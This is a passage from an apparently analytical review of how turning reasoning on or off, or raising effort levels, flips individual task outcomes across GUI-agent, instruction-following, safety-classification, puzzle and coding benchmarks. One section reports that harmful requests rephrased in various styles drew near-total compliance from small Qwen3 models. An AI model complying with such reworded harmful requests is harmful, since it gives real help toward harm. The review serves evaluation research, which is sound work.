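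With the same agent design, Claude with reasoning failed 1 of the 64 tasks it had completed without reasoning (a loss) and completed 12 it had failed (gains). If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. That is decent evidence that reasoning helped, but this was one of 20 comparisons, and the result narrowly misses the 0.0025 threshold set by a strict correction for that many tests (0.05 divided by 20). Claude lost 7 of 52 and 6 of 63 successes with the other two designs, so the 1.6% loss rate here is the lowest of the three estimates. Gains outnumbered losses in all three designs.

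The Claude result also casts some doubt on the rule of thumb. With the SoM design, 13 of 116 outcomes (11%) flipped. The expected excess flip rate is never negative, so reruns within the two modes should on average flip no more tasks than the switch between them. Claude's rerun noise was therefore probably around 11% or lower, not the roughly 24% the rule would give. If Gemini's rerun noise was similarly low, some of its flips came from the switch between modes. Reruns could have settled this, but Zhang and colleagues ran each mode once.

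On ScreenSpot, losses outnumbered gains by 181 to 37, 177 to 28 and, for Claude, 90 to 9, which is too lopsided for chance to be a plausible explanation. Something in the reasoning condition made these models much worse at giving coordinates. For Gemini, the cause may be the change of model, because the test doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in how Google trained Flash Thinking. Claude had the same weights in both conditions, so its drop from 138 correct boxes to 57 is the study's clearest evidence that reasoning hurt performance.

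Yet with a center point as the requested format, reasoning raised the same Claude's score on the same screenshots from 32 correct answers to 75. If reasoning simply damaged its ability to find things on a screen, this score should have fallen too. Even without reasoning, Claude found at least 106 targets with a normalized box that it missed with a center point, so it could evidently locate them and presumably failed to express their position in the required numbers. The paper's example of a normalized box uses a scale from 0 to 1, while its example of a normalized point is [255, 370], and a model that confuses two such scales will miss nearly everything. Reasoning may have caused that kind of mistake in one format and corrected it in another.

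On ScreenSpot, knowing that Gemini had found a target barely helped predict whether Flash Thinking would find it too. In all three formats, actual losses were between 87% and 92% of the number expected if the two models' successes were unrelated, compared with about 30% for the image network that Yan and colleagues trained twice. On AndroidControl with past actions, where the prompt supplied the positions of the elements, the figure was 37%.

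### Whether the gains made up for the losses

In Zhang and colleagues' table, the gains from reasoning exceed the losses in 11 of the 20 comparisons, the losses exceed the gains in 8, and one is a tie. This contradicts their claim that the gains don't compensate for the losses in most cases. They name Claude on AndroidWorld with SoM as the exception.

The overall total does favour losses, by 781 to 516, but only because of ScreenSpot, which had 513 losses and 175 gains. On the other two benchmarks there were 341 gains and 268 losses. (These sums count the same tasks several times, once for each setup and model, so they are only a rough tally.)

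Losses exceeded gains in seven of Gemini's ten setups, but gains exceeded losses in eight of Claude's. So the statement holds for the Gemini pair, which used two different models for reasoning off and on, but not for the Claude pair, where only the reasoning setting changed.

Their other claim, that real benefits and harms counterbalance each other, can't be tested without measuring noise, which takes more than one run per mode. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also ran each of their main agent tasks once per setting, but they are more careful. They call the reversals they found "observed reversals", which chance can produce even when the success rate hasn't dropped.

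Claude's reasoning budget was small, at 1,024 tokens, and a larger one might have helped or hurt. Claude probably seldom used it up on ScreenSpot, where its output averaged 238.5 tokens with reasoning and 37.6 without. On AndroidWorld, reasoning helped Claude on easy and medium tasks and made almost no difference on hard ones. Scoring also limits what the results show, since Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Claude's AndroidControl losses to faults in the benchmark.

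### Later tests on recorded screens

Later work on screen-operating agents has mostly found that reasoning lowers accuracy when the test is a single action on a recorded screen. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with reasoning on and off: two versions of MiMo-VL, a general model for images and text, and two sizes of GUI-Owl, a model trained to operate screens. Each model ran on five benchmarks, one of which had two kinds of instruction, for a total of 24 comparisons. A step passed only if both the type of action and its details matched the recording. The models scored higher with reasoning off in 21 of the 24 comparisons, by as much as 14 points.

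The three exceptions were all on CAGUI, a set of tasks in Chinese apps. All four models did better without reasoning on HyperTrack, which also uses Chinese apps, so language alone can't explain the exceptions. Unlike most models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher with reasoning in all four AndroidControl designs.

These are averages, but Qu and colleagues also repeated the same steps many times, which the 2025 study did not do. They had each model attempt 3,438 steps from the five benchmarks 512 times each in each mode. The share of attempts in which the model chose the correct action, which they call decision stability, directly estimates the pass probabilities p and q. With 512 attempts, its standard error is at most about two percentage points.

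They found that reasoning raised the pass probability on steps where the model was unreliable without it, and lowered it on steps where the model was already reliable. Some of this pattern is unavoidable. A step that passes every time can only get worse, and one that always fails can only get better, so almost any change to the setup will look like this. In fact, Qu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they left the reasoning setting alone and changed only the history that the model received. The more telling result is which side outweighed the other. On the steps where reasoning noticeably changed how varied the model's actions were, their published counts add up as follows:

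| Model | Steps where the pass probability rose | Steps where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 283 | 416 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 430 | 904 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B is also trained for screen tasks, and a change in its prompt turned reasoning on, so both rows compare the same weights with and without reasoning. With this many attempts, sampling noise is unlikely to have caused the imbalance. The counts include changes of any size, so they don't show how many steps went from near-certain success to near-certain failure.

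Reasoning also made the models' actions more varied, which lowered their scores with one attempt per step but raised them when any success in eight attempts counted. Suppose that without reasoning a model always passes one step and always fails another. It scores 50% however many attempts it gets. If reasoning changes the two pass probabilities to 80% and 15%, the average on one attempt drops to 47.5%, but the chance of at least one success in eight is nearly 100% for the first step and 73% for the second, an average of about 86%. The any-of-eight score therefore doesn't reflect the first step's drop from 100% to 80%.

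### Tests of grounding alone

Later studies have found losses like those on ScreenSpot, but most of them train separate models to answer with or without reasoning, so they compare training methods as much as modes. *GUI-G²* (2025) reports 93.3% accuracy without reasoning and 88.7% with it on ScreenSpot-v2, a later version of the benchmark. Both scores are far above 53%, the best in the phone study, so the loss isn't confined to models that can barely do the task. It is also much smaller than the drop from 50% to 22% in Gemini's normalized boxes. In *GUI-Libra* (2026), training on long reasoning lowered grounding accuracy substantially, while training without reasoning lowered it only slightly. Longer responses also went with lower accuracy, though hard targets might simply draw longer responses.

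*UI-AGILE* (2025) found that models that answered directly were slightly better at grounding but much worse at general agent tasks than models that reasoned first. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a simulated household. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus thought before each action, their scores rose for describing a scene and planning, but fell for walking to an object and aiming the camera at it.

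By contrast, GUI-CURSOR, a model described in *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025), was significantly less accurate without reasoning. It finds its target by moving a cursor in steps and looking at where it has landed. Unlike a model that must give the coordinates in one attempt, it can therefore reason about its last miss.

### Later tests in live apps

In live apps, where agents can see the result of a bad tap and recover, they score higher on average with reasoning. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, extended AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and tested the Instruct and Thinking versions of four models. The Thinking version did better in all four pairs, by 1.3 to 10.6 points. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest gap, with 62.7% for the Thinking version and 52.1% for the Instruct version. In Qu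 and colleagues' tests on recorded screens, the Instruct version of that model had scored higher on every benchmark.

Qu's data contain a similar reversal across sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct model beat the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model on recorded steps (60.4% to 54.5%) but lost to it on AndroidWorld (47.6% to 52.0%). Reasoning can therefore appear harmful on a static test even in models that complete more tasks with it. Both results come from separately trained versions, so training may account for some of the difference. The scoring rule in the 236-task test also favours models whose attempts vary, because it counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

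Gan and colleagues also disrupted the agents as they worked, in one test by forcing them into a repeating cycle of screens. In that test, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B completed 87 of 236 tasks (36.9%) and the Instruct version completed 113 (47.9%), so the Thinking version must have failed at least 26 tasks that the Instruct version completed. Without the disruption, the Thinking version completed 25 more tasks than the Instruct version, which completed 123. The Thinking version could have failed none of those 123 tasks or as many as 88, and the published averages don't narrow the range.

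## Switching reasoning on and off in one and the same model

In the phone study, losses mostly outnumbered gains for the two Gemini models, but not for Claude, which ran both modes on the same weights. Using the same weights rules out model size, training data and training method as causes of any difference between the modes, so the difference must come from the reasoning setting, something that changes along with it, or chance.

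In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) show how much training alone can affect a model's safety. They gave harmful requests to 12 versions of the open model OLMo 3, and a judge model decided whether each answer gave real help with the harm. On the 1,200 requests of the AILuminate benchmark, the final Think version gave unsafe answers to 15.3%, the final Instruct version to 9.8%, and an earlier checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of the Instruct version to only 4.8%. Further training had roughly doubled the unsafe rate of a model that doesn't use a reasoning mode. This rise was nearly as large as the gap between the final Instruct and Think versions, so that gap may come from differences in training rather than from reasoning. On a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, the rates of five other versions, which the developers trained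 toward different goals, ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* retracts a conclusion based on comparing separately trained models. That comparison had suggested that reasoning makes models worse at knowing when not to give advice in emotional-support conversations. The harm disappeared when each of 11 models was tested with reasoning on and off. The pooled change was a rise of 0.17 points on scales from 1 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. This is good evidence against a large average harm, but an average can't rule out reversals in individual conversations.

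Even when the weights are the same, the prompt template may differ between modes, and experimenters often allow longer outputs with reasoning on. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave their models up to 2,048 tokens with reasoning off and 8,192 with it on. They describe reasoning mode as a switch that a user can flip, and don't claim to have isolated the effect of the reasoning text.

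### Flips on 541 checkable prompts

Outside agent tests, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives the most detailed counts comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off. It uses IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as to use no commas or to write exactly 100 words. Many prompts contain more than one instruction, and an answer passes only if it follows all of them. Five sizes of Qwen3 and four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family answered every prompt in both modes. The scoring software removed the reasoning before checking the answer, so a comma in the reasoning didn't count as a violation.

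The paper gives lost and gained prompts as percentages, which are converted below into counts of whole prompts. The loss shares and exact McNemar p-values are calculated from these counts. In the Hunyuan rows, gained minus lost differs from the paper's change in accuracy by one or two prompts, too little to affect any conclusion here.

| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Lost | Gained | Net change (points) | Flip rate | Loss share | p-value |
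|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 338 | 64 | 45 | −3.5 | 20.1% | 18.9% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 395 | 43 | 30 | −2.4 | 13.5% | 10.9% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 406 | 35 | 28 | −1.3 | 11.6% | 8.6% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 414 | 29 | 26 | −0.6 | 10.2% | 7.0% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 412 | 37 | 25 | −2.2 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.16 |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 260 | 61 | 71 | +1.7 | 24.4% | 23.5% | 0.43 |
| Hunyuan-4B | 332 | 49 | 68 | +3.3 | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.10 |
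| Hunyuan-7B | 343 | 63 | 64 | 0.0 | 23.5% | 18.4% | 1 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 384 | 46 | 56 | +1.5 | 18.9% | 12.0% | 0.37 |

Switching reasoning on or off changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points in either direction, but 10% to 24% of prompts flipped between pass and fail. Hunyuan-7B passed 343 prompts in each mode, even though nearly a quarter of its outcomes changed. With reasoning, it failed 18% of the prompts it had passed without reasoning.

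None of the nine changes in accuracy is statistically significant on its own. All five Qwen3 models scored lower with reasoning, which hints at a small real harm, but the models are closely related and answered the same prompts, so their results aren't independent.

The loss shares are also about what a rerun with random sampling might produce. Wang's rule of thumb (half the error rate) gives 18.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 18.3% for Hunyuan-7B, which almost exactly match the observed shares. For the larger Qwen3 models, the observed shares are well below the prediction (7.0% observed against 11.7% predicted for the 14B model).

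However, all the models used greedy decoding, so a rerun should repeat nearly every outcome. Senthil Kumar reran the Qwen3 comparisons with two other random seeds, and the net change for each model varied by no more than 0.55 points, or three prompts. The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so any variation probably came from rounding.

The paper doesn't report how many individual prompts flipped between seeds. If reruns of Qwen3-14B in each mode had flipped as many prompts as switching modes did, its net change would typically have shifted by about ten prompts from one seed to the next. It shifted by three at most, which suggests that reruns flipped far fewer prompts and that most of the 29 lost prompts would probably be lost again.

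The losses are therefore repeatable, but something other than reasoning may make those prompts hard. The experiment did not include harmless rewordings of the prompts, which would have shown how many results flip after an irrelevant change.

### Which instructions the models followed better or worse

Better evidence for a real effect comes from sorting the results by kind of instruction. IFEval has 25 kinds, and Senthil Kumar put them into three groups:

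| Group | Number of kinds | Examples | Effect of reasoning in Qwen3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | reach a word count, use a letter a set number of times, highlight enough sections | +5.3 |
| Precision | 9 | use only capitals, avoid commas, end with an exact phrase, repeat the prompt word for word | −8.5 |
| Neutral | 11 | include certain keywords, add a title, write a set number of bullet points | +0.6 |

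The Qwen3 column proves little, because Senthil Kumar made the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results. A kind of instruction went into the Precision group if reasoning consistently lowered its pass rate, so the group was bound to show a harm. The test came when Senthil Kumar applied the same groups, unchanged, to Hunyuan:

| Effect of reasoning (points) | Hunyuan-1.8B | Hunyuan-4B | Hunyuan-7B | Hunyuan-A13B |
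|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +20.1 | +16.0 | +10.6 | +16.1 |
| Precision | −9.6 | −5.3 | −9.2 | −7.4 |
| Neutral | +4.1 | +1.6 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

All four models improved on Planning and got worse on Precision, although none scored lower overall. The groups were based on Qwen3 but also predicted the direction of change in another company's models, which would not be expected if the flips were arbitrary. Some of the losses on exact-form instructions are therefore very likely real effects of the reasoning setting. Longer answers account for much, but not all, of the drop in the Qwen3 models.

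However, Hunyuan answered the same 541 prompts, so this replication covers new models but not new instructions. A quirk of a few prompts could affect both families, especially since the group averages weight each kind of instruction equally, no matter how few prompts contain it.

The group names are also broader than the data justify. Counting the sentences, paragraphs or bullet points in an answer is in the Neutral group because the results for all three were mixed, even though these tasks would seem to require planning. Writing in JSON, a strict data format in which one misplaced character can make the whole answer invalid, is also in that group. It would be safer to say that reasoning helped with certain counting instructions than that it helps with counting.

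Even when reasoning helps with a kind of instruction on average, it can make a model fail on a particular instruction that it followed without reasoning. The five Qwen3 models together made 773 attempts at Planning instructions in each mode. They followed the instruction in both modes 557 times, only with reasoning 73 times and only without it 39 times, which is a loss share of 6.5%.

### Unsafe answers with reasoning on

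Reasoning might be expected to make a model safer, since it gives the model a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Latif and colleagues tested this by giving harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off and on. A loss here is a request that the model handles safely without reasoning and unsafely with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Paired difference (points) | Significant at the 5% level |
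|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 | yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 | yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | no (p = 0.0535) |

The paired difference covers only requests that have a recorded answer in both modes, so it doesn't always match the other two columns. The significance column uses McNemar's test.

Latif and colleagues give the rates of safe answers but not the number of requests that flipped each way, so we can calculate only the minimum share of safe answers that reasoning made unsafe. Qwen3-1.7B answered 68.3% of requests safely without reasoning and 59.2% with it, so reasoning must have reversed at least 13% of its safe answers. For the 8B model, the minimum is only about 2%. The true shares could be much higher if reasoning also made many unsafe answers safe.

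SORRY-Bench's own judge model also rated all four sizes as complying with more harmful requests when they reasoned, so the pattern isn't specific to one judge. But the models gave only one response per request in each mode, so the individual reversals are uncertain.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how unstable such measurements can be. Latif and colleagues trained versions of a different model to be safer and tested them twice on 200 requests, with greedy decoding and the same recorded settings. One trained version's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points below it in the other. The Qwen3 comparison used more requests, but the 1.7-point difference for the 8B model is still small compared with that 8.5-point change.

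The increases look larger if unsafe content in the reasoning also counts, with the unsafe rate rising by 5.2 to 13.4 points, a highly significant increase at all four model sizes. Users of an open model can read its reasoning, so harmful help there matters even if the final answer is a refusal. But the measure is an uneven test of whether reasoning changes behaviour, because either the reasoning or the answer can fail when reasoning is on, and only the answer can when it is off.

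Latif and colleagues also rephrased the harmful requests in 20 styles and found that wording affected compliance more than whether reasoning was on. Under whichever style worked best, the Qwen3 models complied with 97.9% to 99.1% of requests with reasoning on and 92.6% to 95.3% with it off. Switching reasoning off would therefore give little protection against someone who tries several phrasings.

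All these results come from small models in one family. Some developers train models to reason about safety rules before they answer, and reasoning could well have the opposite effect in those models.

### Detecting unsafe text with few false alarms

Models can also flag unsafe text written by others, and the effect of reasoning then depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) covers these safety filters and also detectors of hallucinations, defined there as answers that a source document doesn't support.

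Their filters score each text by the probability that the model assigns to the label "unsafe". The usual rule flags every text that scores above 50%. An operator who can accept false alarms on only 1% of safe texts has to raise this threshold until the filter flags no more than that share. Recall is the share of unsafe texts that the filter still catches.

QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, reasons by default, and Chegini and colleagues switched this off with an empty reasoning block. On safety classification, its accuracy under the usual rule was almost the same without reasoning (80.4%) as with it (80.6%). But at a 1% false-alarm rate, its recall was 31.7% without reasoning and only 8.1% with it. At that rate, the model must therefore have missed, when reasoning, at least 74% of the unsafe texts it caught without reasoning.

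Two other reasoning models that the researchers switched in the same way also lost recall on safety:

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Recall at 1% false alarms, off | Recall at 1% false alarms, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| K2-Think | 81.7% | 82.4% | 39.8% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

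The conflict is clearest in a version of Llama 3 8B that Chegini and colleagues trained for safety classification. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Someone choosing a mode by accuracy would switch reasoning on and, at that false-alarm rate, lose about two thirds of what the filter catches without it.

This happens because reasoning pushes scores toward 0% or 100%, even when the model is wrong. In one example, a user asked for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The request was harmless, and at the start of its reasoning the model gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe. As the model mentioned scams and get-rich-quick schemes, the probability rose to 99%. To avoid false alarms like this one, the operator has to set the threshold so high that the model also misses many unsafe texts.

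A different prompt can recover some of the lost recall. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on one dataset of user requests. So part of the loss came from how the model expressed its confidence, not from a weaker ability to tell safe from unsafe. Even with such prompts, the models generally did better at the strict threshold with reasoning off.

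One exception is CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall of unsupported answers from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made few false alarms on these questions even under the usual rule, so raising the threshold only slightly reduced its performance.

QwQ-32B's average recall across all six hallucination datasets was 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it, but averaging the scores from the two modes raised it to 58.0%. The combined scores could beat both only if each mode's scores contained information that the other's lacked. This fits the idea that reasoning corrects some errors and introduces others, but Chegini and colleagues don't count the texts that changed in each direction.

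### Path puzzles with large gains

Reasoning almost certainly helps with some tasks. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses puzzles in which a solver draws a continuous line through a grid from a start to an end point. The line has to obey rules set by symbols on the grid, such as passing through every dot or separating stones of different colours. Humans solve 98% of the puzzles.

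Kaesberg and colleagues ran two sizes of Qwen3 on 500 puzzles with reasoning on and off. In one format the model wrote out the whole path at once. In the other, called Spatial-Gym, it chose one step at a time from a list of legal moves. The paper has no counts of lost and gained puzzles, but the accuracies limit what they can be:

| Model and format | Solved with reasoning off | Solved with reasoning on | Lost, at most | Gained, at least |
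|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, whole path | 6 | 63 | 6 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole path | 7 | 26 | 7 | 19 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 17 | 51 | 17 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, step by step | 11 | 53 | 11 | 42 |

Even if reasoning had made the model fail every puzzle it solved without reasoning, gains would still outnumber losses by at least three to one, and McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.002 in every row. The benefit can therefore be established without puzzle-by-puzzle data.

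The loss share, however, could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the models solved so few puzzles without reasoning. Many of those successes may also have been luck. An agent that picks its steps at random solves 2.4% of the puzzles, or about 12, while Qwen3-32B without reasoning solved 11. If the model fails some of those 11 with reasoning on, that is weak evidence that reasoning did harm, since the random agent would also fail most of its solved puzzles on a second try.

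Reasoning also helped in the step-by-step format, where the software offered only legal moves. With reasoning on, the models reached the end point in 60% to 68% of puzzles, compared with 39% to 45% with it off. The gains therefore can't come only from preventing format errors and impossible lines, which can make a model fail when it writes out a whole path.

The prompt in that format also allowed the model to think step by step before naming its move, so Qwen3 could still write some reasoning in its visible answer when the reasoning mode was off. It isn't clear how often it did so, and comparing the two settings therefore doesn't necessarily compare reasoning with no reasoning.

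### Letters, lengths and palindromes

SyntaxBench consists of small tasks on strings, such as counting letters or finding the longest word in a list. Larni and colleagues list three models with reasoning both on and off, but only one gives a usable comparison.

On most tasks, Gemma 4 31B scored nearly the same with reasoning on as with it off, which Larni and colleagues take to mean that its reasoning added nothing useful. However, their table of token use lists zero reasoning tokens for the model on all six tasks, even with reasoning on. Either the software failed to record the reasoning or the model never reasoned, in which case the two conditions were the same and we would expect similar scores.

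The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model always reasons, and its "off" setting only stops the software from accounting for the reasoning separately. It scored 99.8% at finding the longest string with the setting on and 43.3% with it off, but the difference can't be the effect of removing reasoning. More than a third of its responses in the off setting weren't valid answers in the required format.

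With four worked examples in the prompt, the remaining model, Qwen3.6-27B, counted the characters correctly in 392 of 400 strings without reasoning and in all 400 with reasoning. Reasoning therefore corrected eight errors and introduced none.

The same model did worse with reasoning when it had to say whether a string was a palindrome (reads the same backwards). The test had 800 strings, half of them palindromes. With four worked examples, the model got 762 right without reasoning and 709 with it. Larni and colleagues also report that losses, the strings it got right only without reasoning, were 27.5 times as frequent as gains, the strings it got right only with reasoning. These figures imply 55 losses and 2 gains, so reasoning led to a wrong answer on 7.2% of the strings the model got right without it. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once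 in a trillion tests.

With reasoning on, the model correctly rejected all 400 strings that weren't palindromes, so all 55 losses were palindromes it had recognised without reasoning. Every answer was in a valid format, and a formatting problem would be unlikely to change "yes" to "no" 55 times and almost never do the reverse. This counts against the suggestion by Larni and colleagues that reasoning disturbs the format of answers on easy tasks.

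The harm also depended on the prompt:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct with reasoning off | Correct with reasoning on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 735 | 764 | +29 |
| one | 719 | 655 | −64 |
| four | 762 | 709 | −53 |

Each worked example was a question followed by an answer. These short exchanges may have led the model to check the string less thoroughly in its reasoning, but Larni and colleagues didn't test this. Adding a single example to the prompt was enough to make reasoning harmful instead of helpful, even though the weights, the strings and the reasoning setting were the same in every row.

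## Repeated runs of agents at different effort levels

In the tests of strings and checkable prompts, a model gave one answer per task. A coding agent may take a hundred steps to finish one repair, so two runs have many more chances to diverge by accident. This makes repeated runs more important for agents, but experimenters repeat them less often because each run costs far more.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares average scores on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Three Claude models were run with reasoning off and with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and OpenAI's o4-mini was run at low and high effort. In 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract's description of higher effort "reducing accuracy" in most runs is too strong, because the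 21 include ties. Tossing 36 fair coins would give 21 or more heads about one time in five, so the count is no evidence that reasoning hurts agents more often than it helps them. Average scores also reveal little about individual tasks, because gains on some can hide losses on others.

### Eight models at several effort levels

Sun and colleagues compared outcomes task by task. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They varied the effort level and kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they stopped at "xhigh" because "max", the next and highest level, cost too much.

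Sun and colleagues used four benchmarks, two of which need only a single answer per attempt. The models made ten attempts at each of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2026 and four at each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The other two benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 command-line tasks, and the 44 tasks taken from SWE-Bench Pro involve changes to real code repositories. Each agent attempted each task once per effort level.

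On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it completed at its lowest. At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight of the 76 tasks it completed at high effort (10.5%) and completed five that it failed at high, so its total fell to 73. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.58, so this single pair of runs doesn't show that xhigh is worse than high.

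For some models, the paper also gives the share of tasks completed at the lowest level with reasoning on, the highest level, or both. Subtracting the share completed at the highest level leaves the lost tasks, those completed only at the lowest level. Kimi K3 lost 10 of 69 successes between low and max and gained 6 (p = 0.45). Claude Sonnet 5 lost 6 of about 51 between low and xhigh and gained about 22. GPT-5.6-sol lost 5 of about 68 and gained about 10. At the highest level, these three models therefore failed between 7% and 14% of the tasks they had completed at low effort, even where their total rose.

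On GPQA, a question counted as solved if any of the four attempts was right. When Inkling went from low to medium effort, it solved 16 more questions overall, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. Those five losses are not firm evidence of harm, because guessing could explain them. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so a model that guesses every time has a 22% chance of getting at least one of four attempts right at low effort and none at medium. If Inkling guessed on about 23 questions, we would expect five such losses.

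Some of the losses may also come from limits on time and money. Terminal-Bench tasks have time limits, and a run that exceeds its limit without a correct result counts as a failure. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passes every test still fails if it cost more than $5. Higher effort makes a run more likely to reach either limit, so an agent could fail a task because it took too long or cost too much.

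### Switching reasoning on compared with raising the level

Only the step from "none" to the lowest level with reasoning turns reasoning on; the steps above it do not change the mode. The table shows the Terminal-Bench percentages as counts out of 89 tasks.

| Model | Reasoning off | Lowest level with reasoning on | Highest level tested | Lost by switching on, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 35 | 44 | 63 | 0 |
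| GPT-5.6-terra | 54 | 58 | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 68 | 73 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 51 | 67 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Inkling | 38 | 28 | 33 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 | 50 | 62 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | no off mode tested | 69 | 65 | unknown |

(GLM-5.2's lowest level with reasoning on is called "high". For the other models it is "low".)

Switching reasoning on raised the total for four models and lowered it for three, by 8 to 16 tasks. Once reasoning was on, raising the level lowered the total less often and by fewer tasks. Of the 20 steps between neighbouring levels, 14 raised the total, three left it unchanged and three lowered it, by two, three and seven tasks.

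Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop, from 67 tasks completed with reasoning off to 51 at low effort. It therefore lost at least 16 successes, or 24%. Chance is unlikely to explain this. Even if 20 of the 51 low-effort successes were on the 22 tasks that Sonnet failed without reasoning, which is implausibly many, the p-value would still be about 0.045. But this drop was picked out as the largest of seven, which favours extreme results.

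Reasoning may not be the cause of the drop at low effort either. Claude's effort setting also affects how much the model plans and how many tools it uses. Sun and colleagues set it to low for the low-effort runs, but for the runs without reasoning they describe only turning reasoning off. If those runs kept a higher default effort, going from none to low both turned reasoning on and lowered the effort setting. Sonnet completed 57 tasks at medium, 63 at high and 67 at xhigh. This recovery fits that explanation, but it would also fit an agent that reasons badly when it reasons briefly.

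The drops were not consistent across benchmarks. The original SWE-Bench Pro repositories contained the published fixes, so Sun and colleagues built a corrected version without them. On the corrected version, switching to low effort raised Sonnet's total from 22 to 25 of 44 and lowered DeepSeek's only from 25 to 24. Inkling's total fell again, from 19 to 11, so it lost at least 42% of its successes. But on the AIME problems, the same switch raised Inkling's accuracy from 25.7% to 77.7%.

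### Four attempts per task on DeepSWE

To check whether the reversals depend on having only one run per level, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks. Its developers had tested five of the eight models, running each task four times at each effort level. Sun and colleagues again counted a task as solved if any of the four attempts passed.

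| Model and step | Solved before | Solved after | Lost | Gained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, high to xhigh | 90 | 85 | 12 | 7 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, high to xhigh | not given | one fewer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2, high to max | not given | ten more | 8 | 18 | 0.08 |

With each step up in effort level, every model failed at least one task it had solved at the level below. Four of the five models failed between 2 and 11 tasks at the highest level that they had solved at the lowest. GPT-5.6-luna had no such losses, but it had solved only five tasks at low effort.

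Any-of-four scoring, which Sun and colleagues call stricter than their single-run comparison, is stricter only for tasks a model usually passes, and there were many tasks that Sonnet seldom passed. At xhigh, it succeeded at least once in two attempts on 64.2% of tasks and at least once in four on 75.2%. A rise that large means that, on at least 25 of the 85 tasks it solved, Sonnet succeeded in no more than two of the four attempts. A model with a one-in-four chance of passing a task fails four further attempts 32% of the time, so 25 such tasks would produce about eight false losses even if nothing changed. If the high level had about as many borderline tasks, 12 losses are only modestly more than a rerun would produce.

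Sun and colleagues largely accept this. In a footnote they write that in the four-attempt data such behaviour "persists at rates comparable to chance". This is an important qualification to their main finding. Higher effort doesn't preserve the successes of lower effort, but running the same effort level again doesn't preserve them either.

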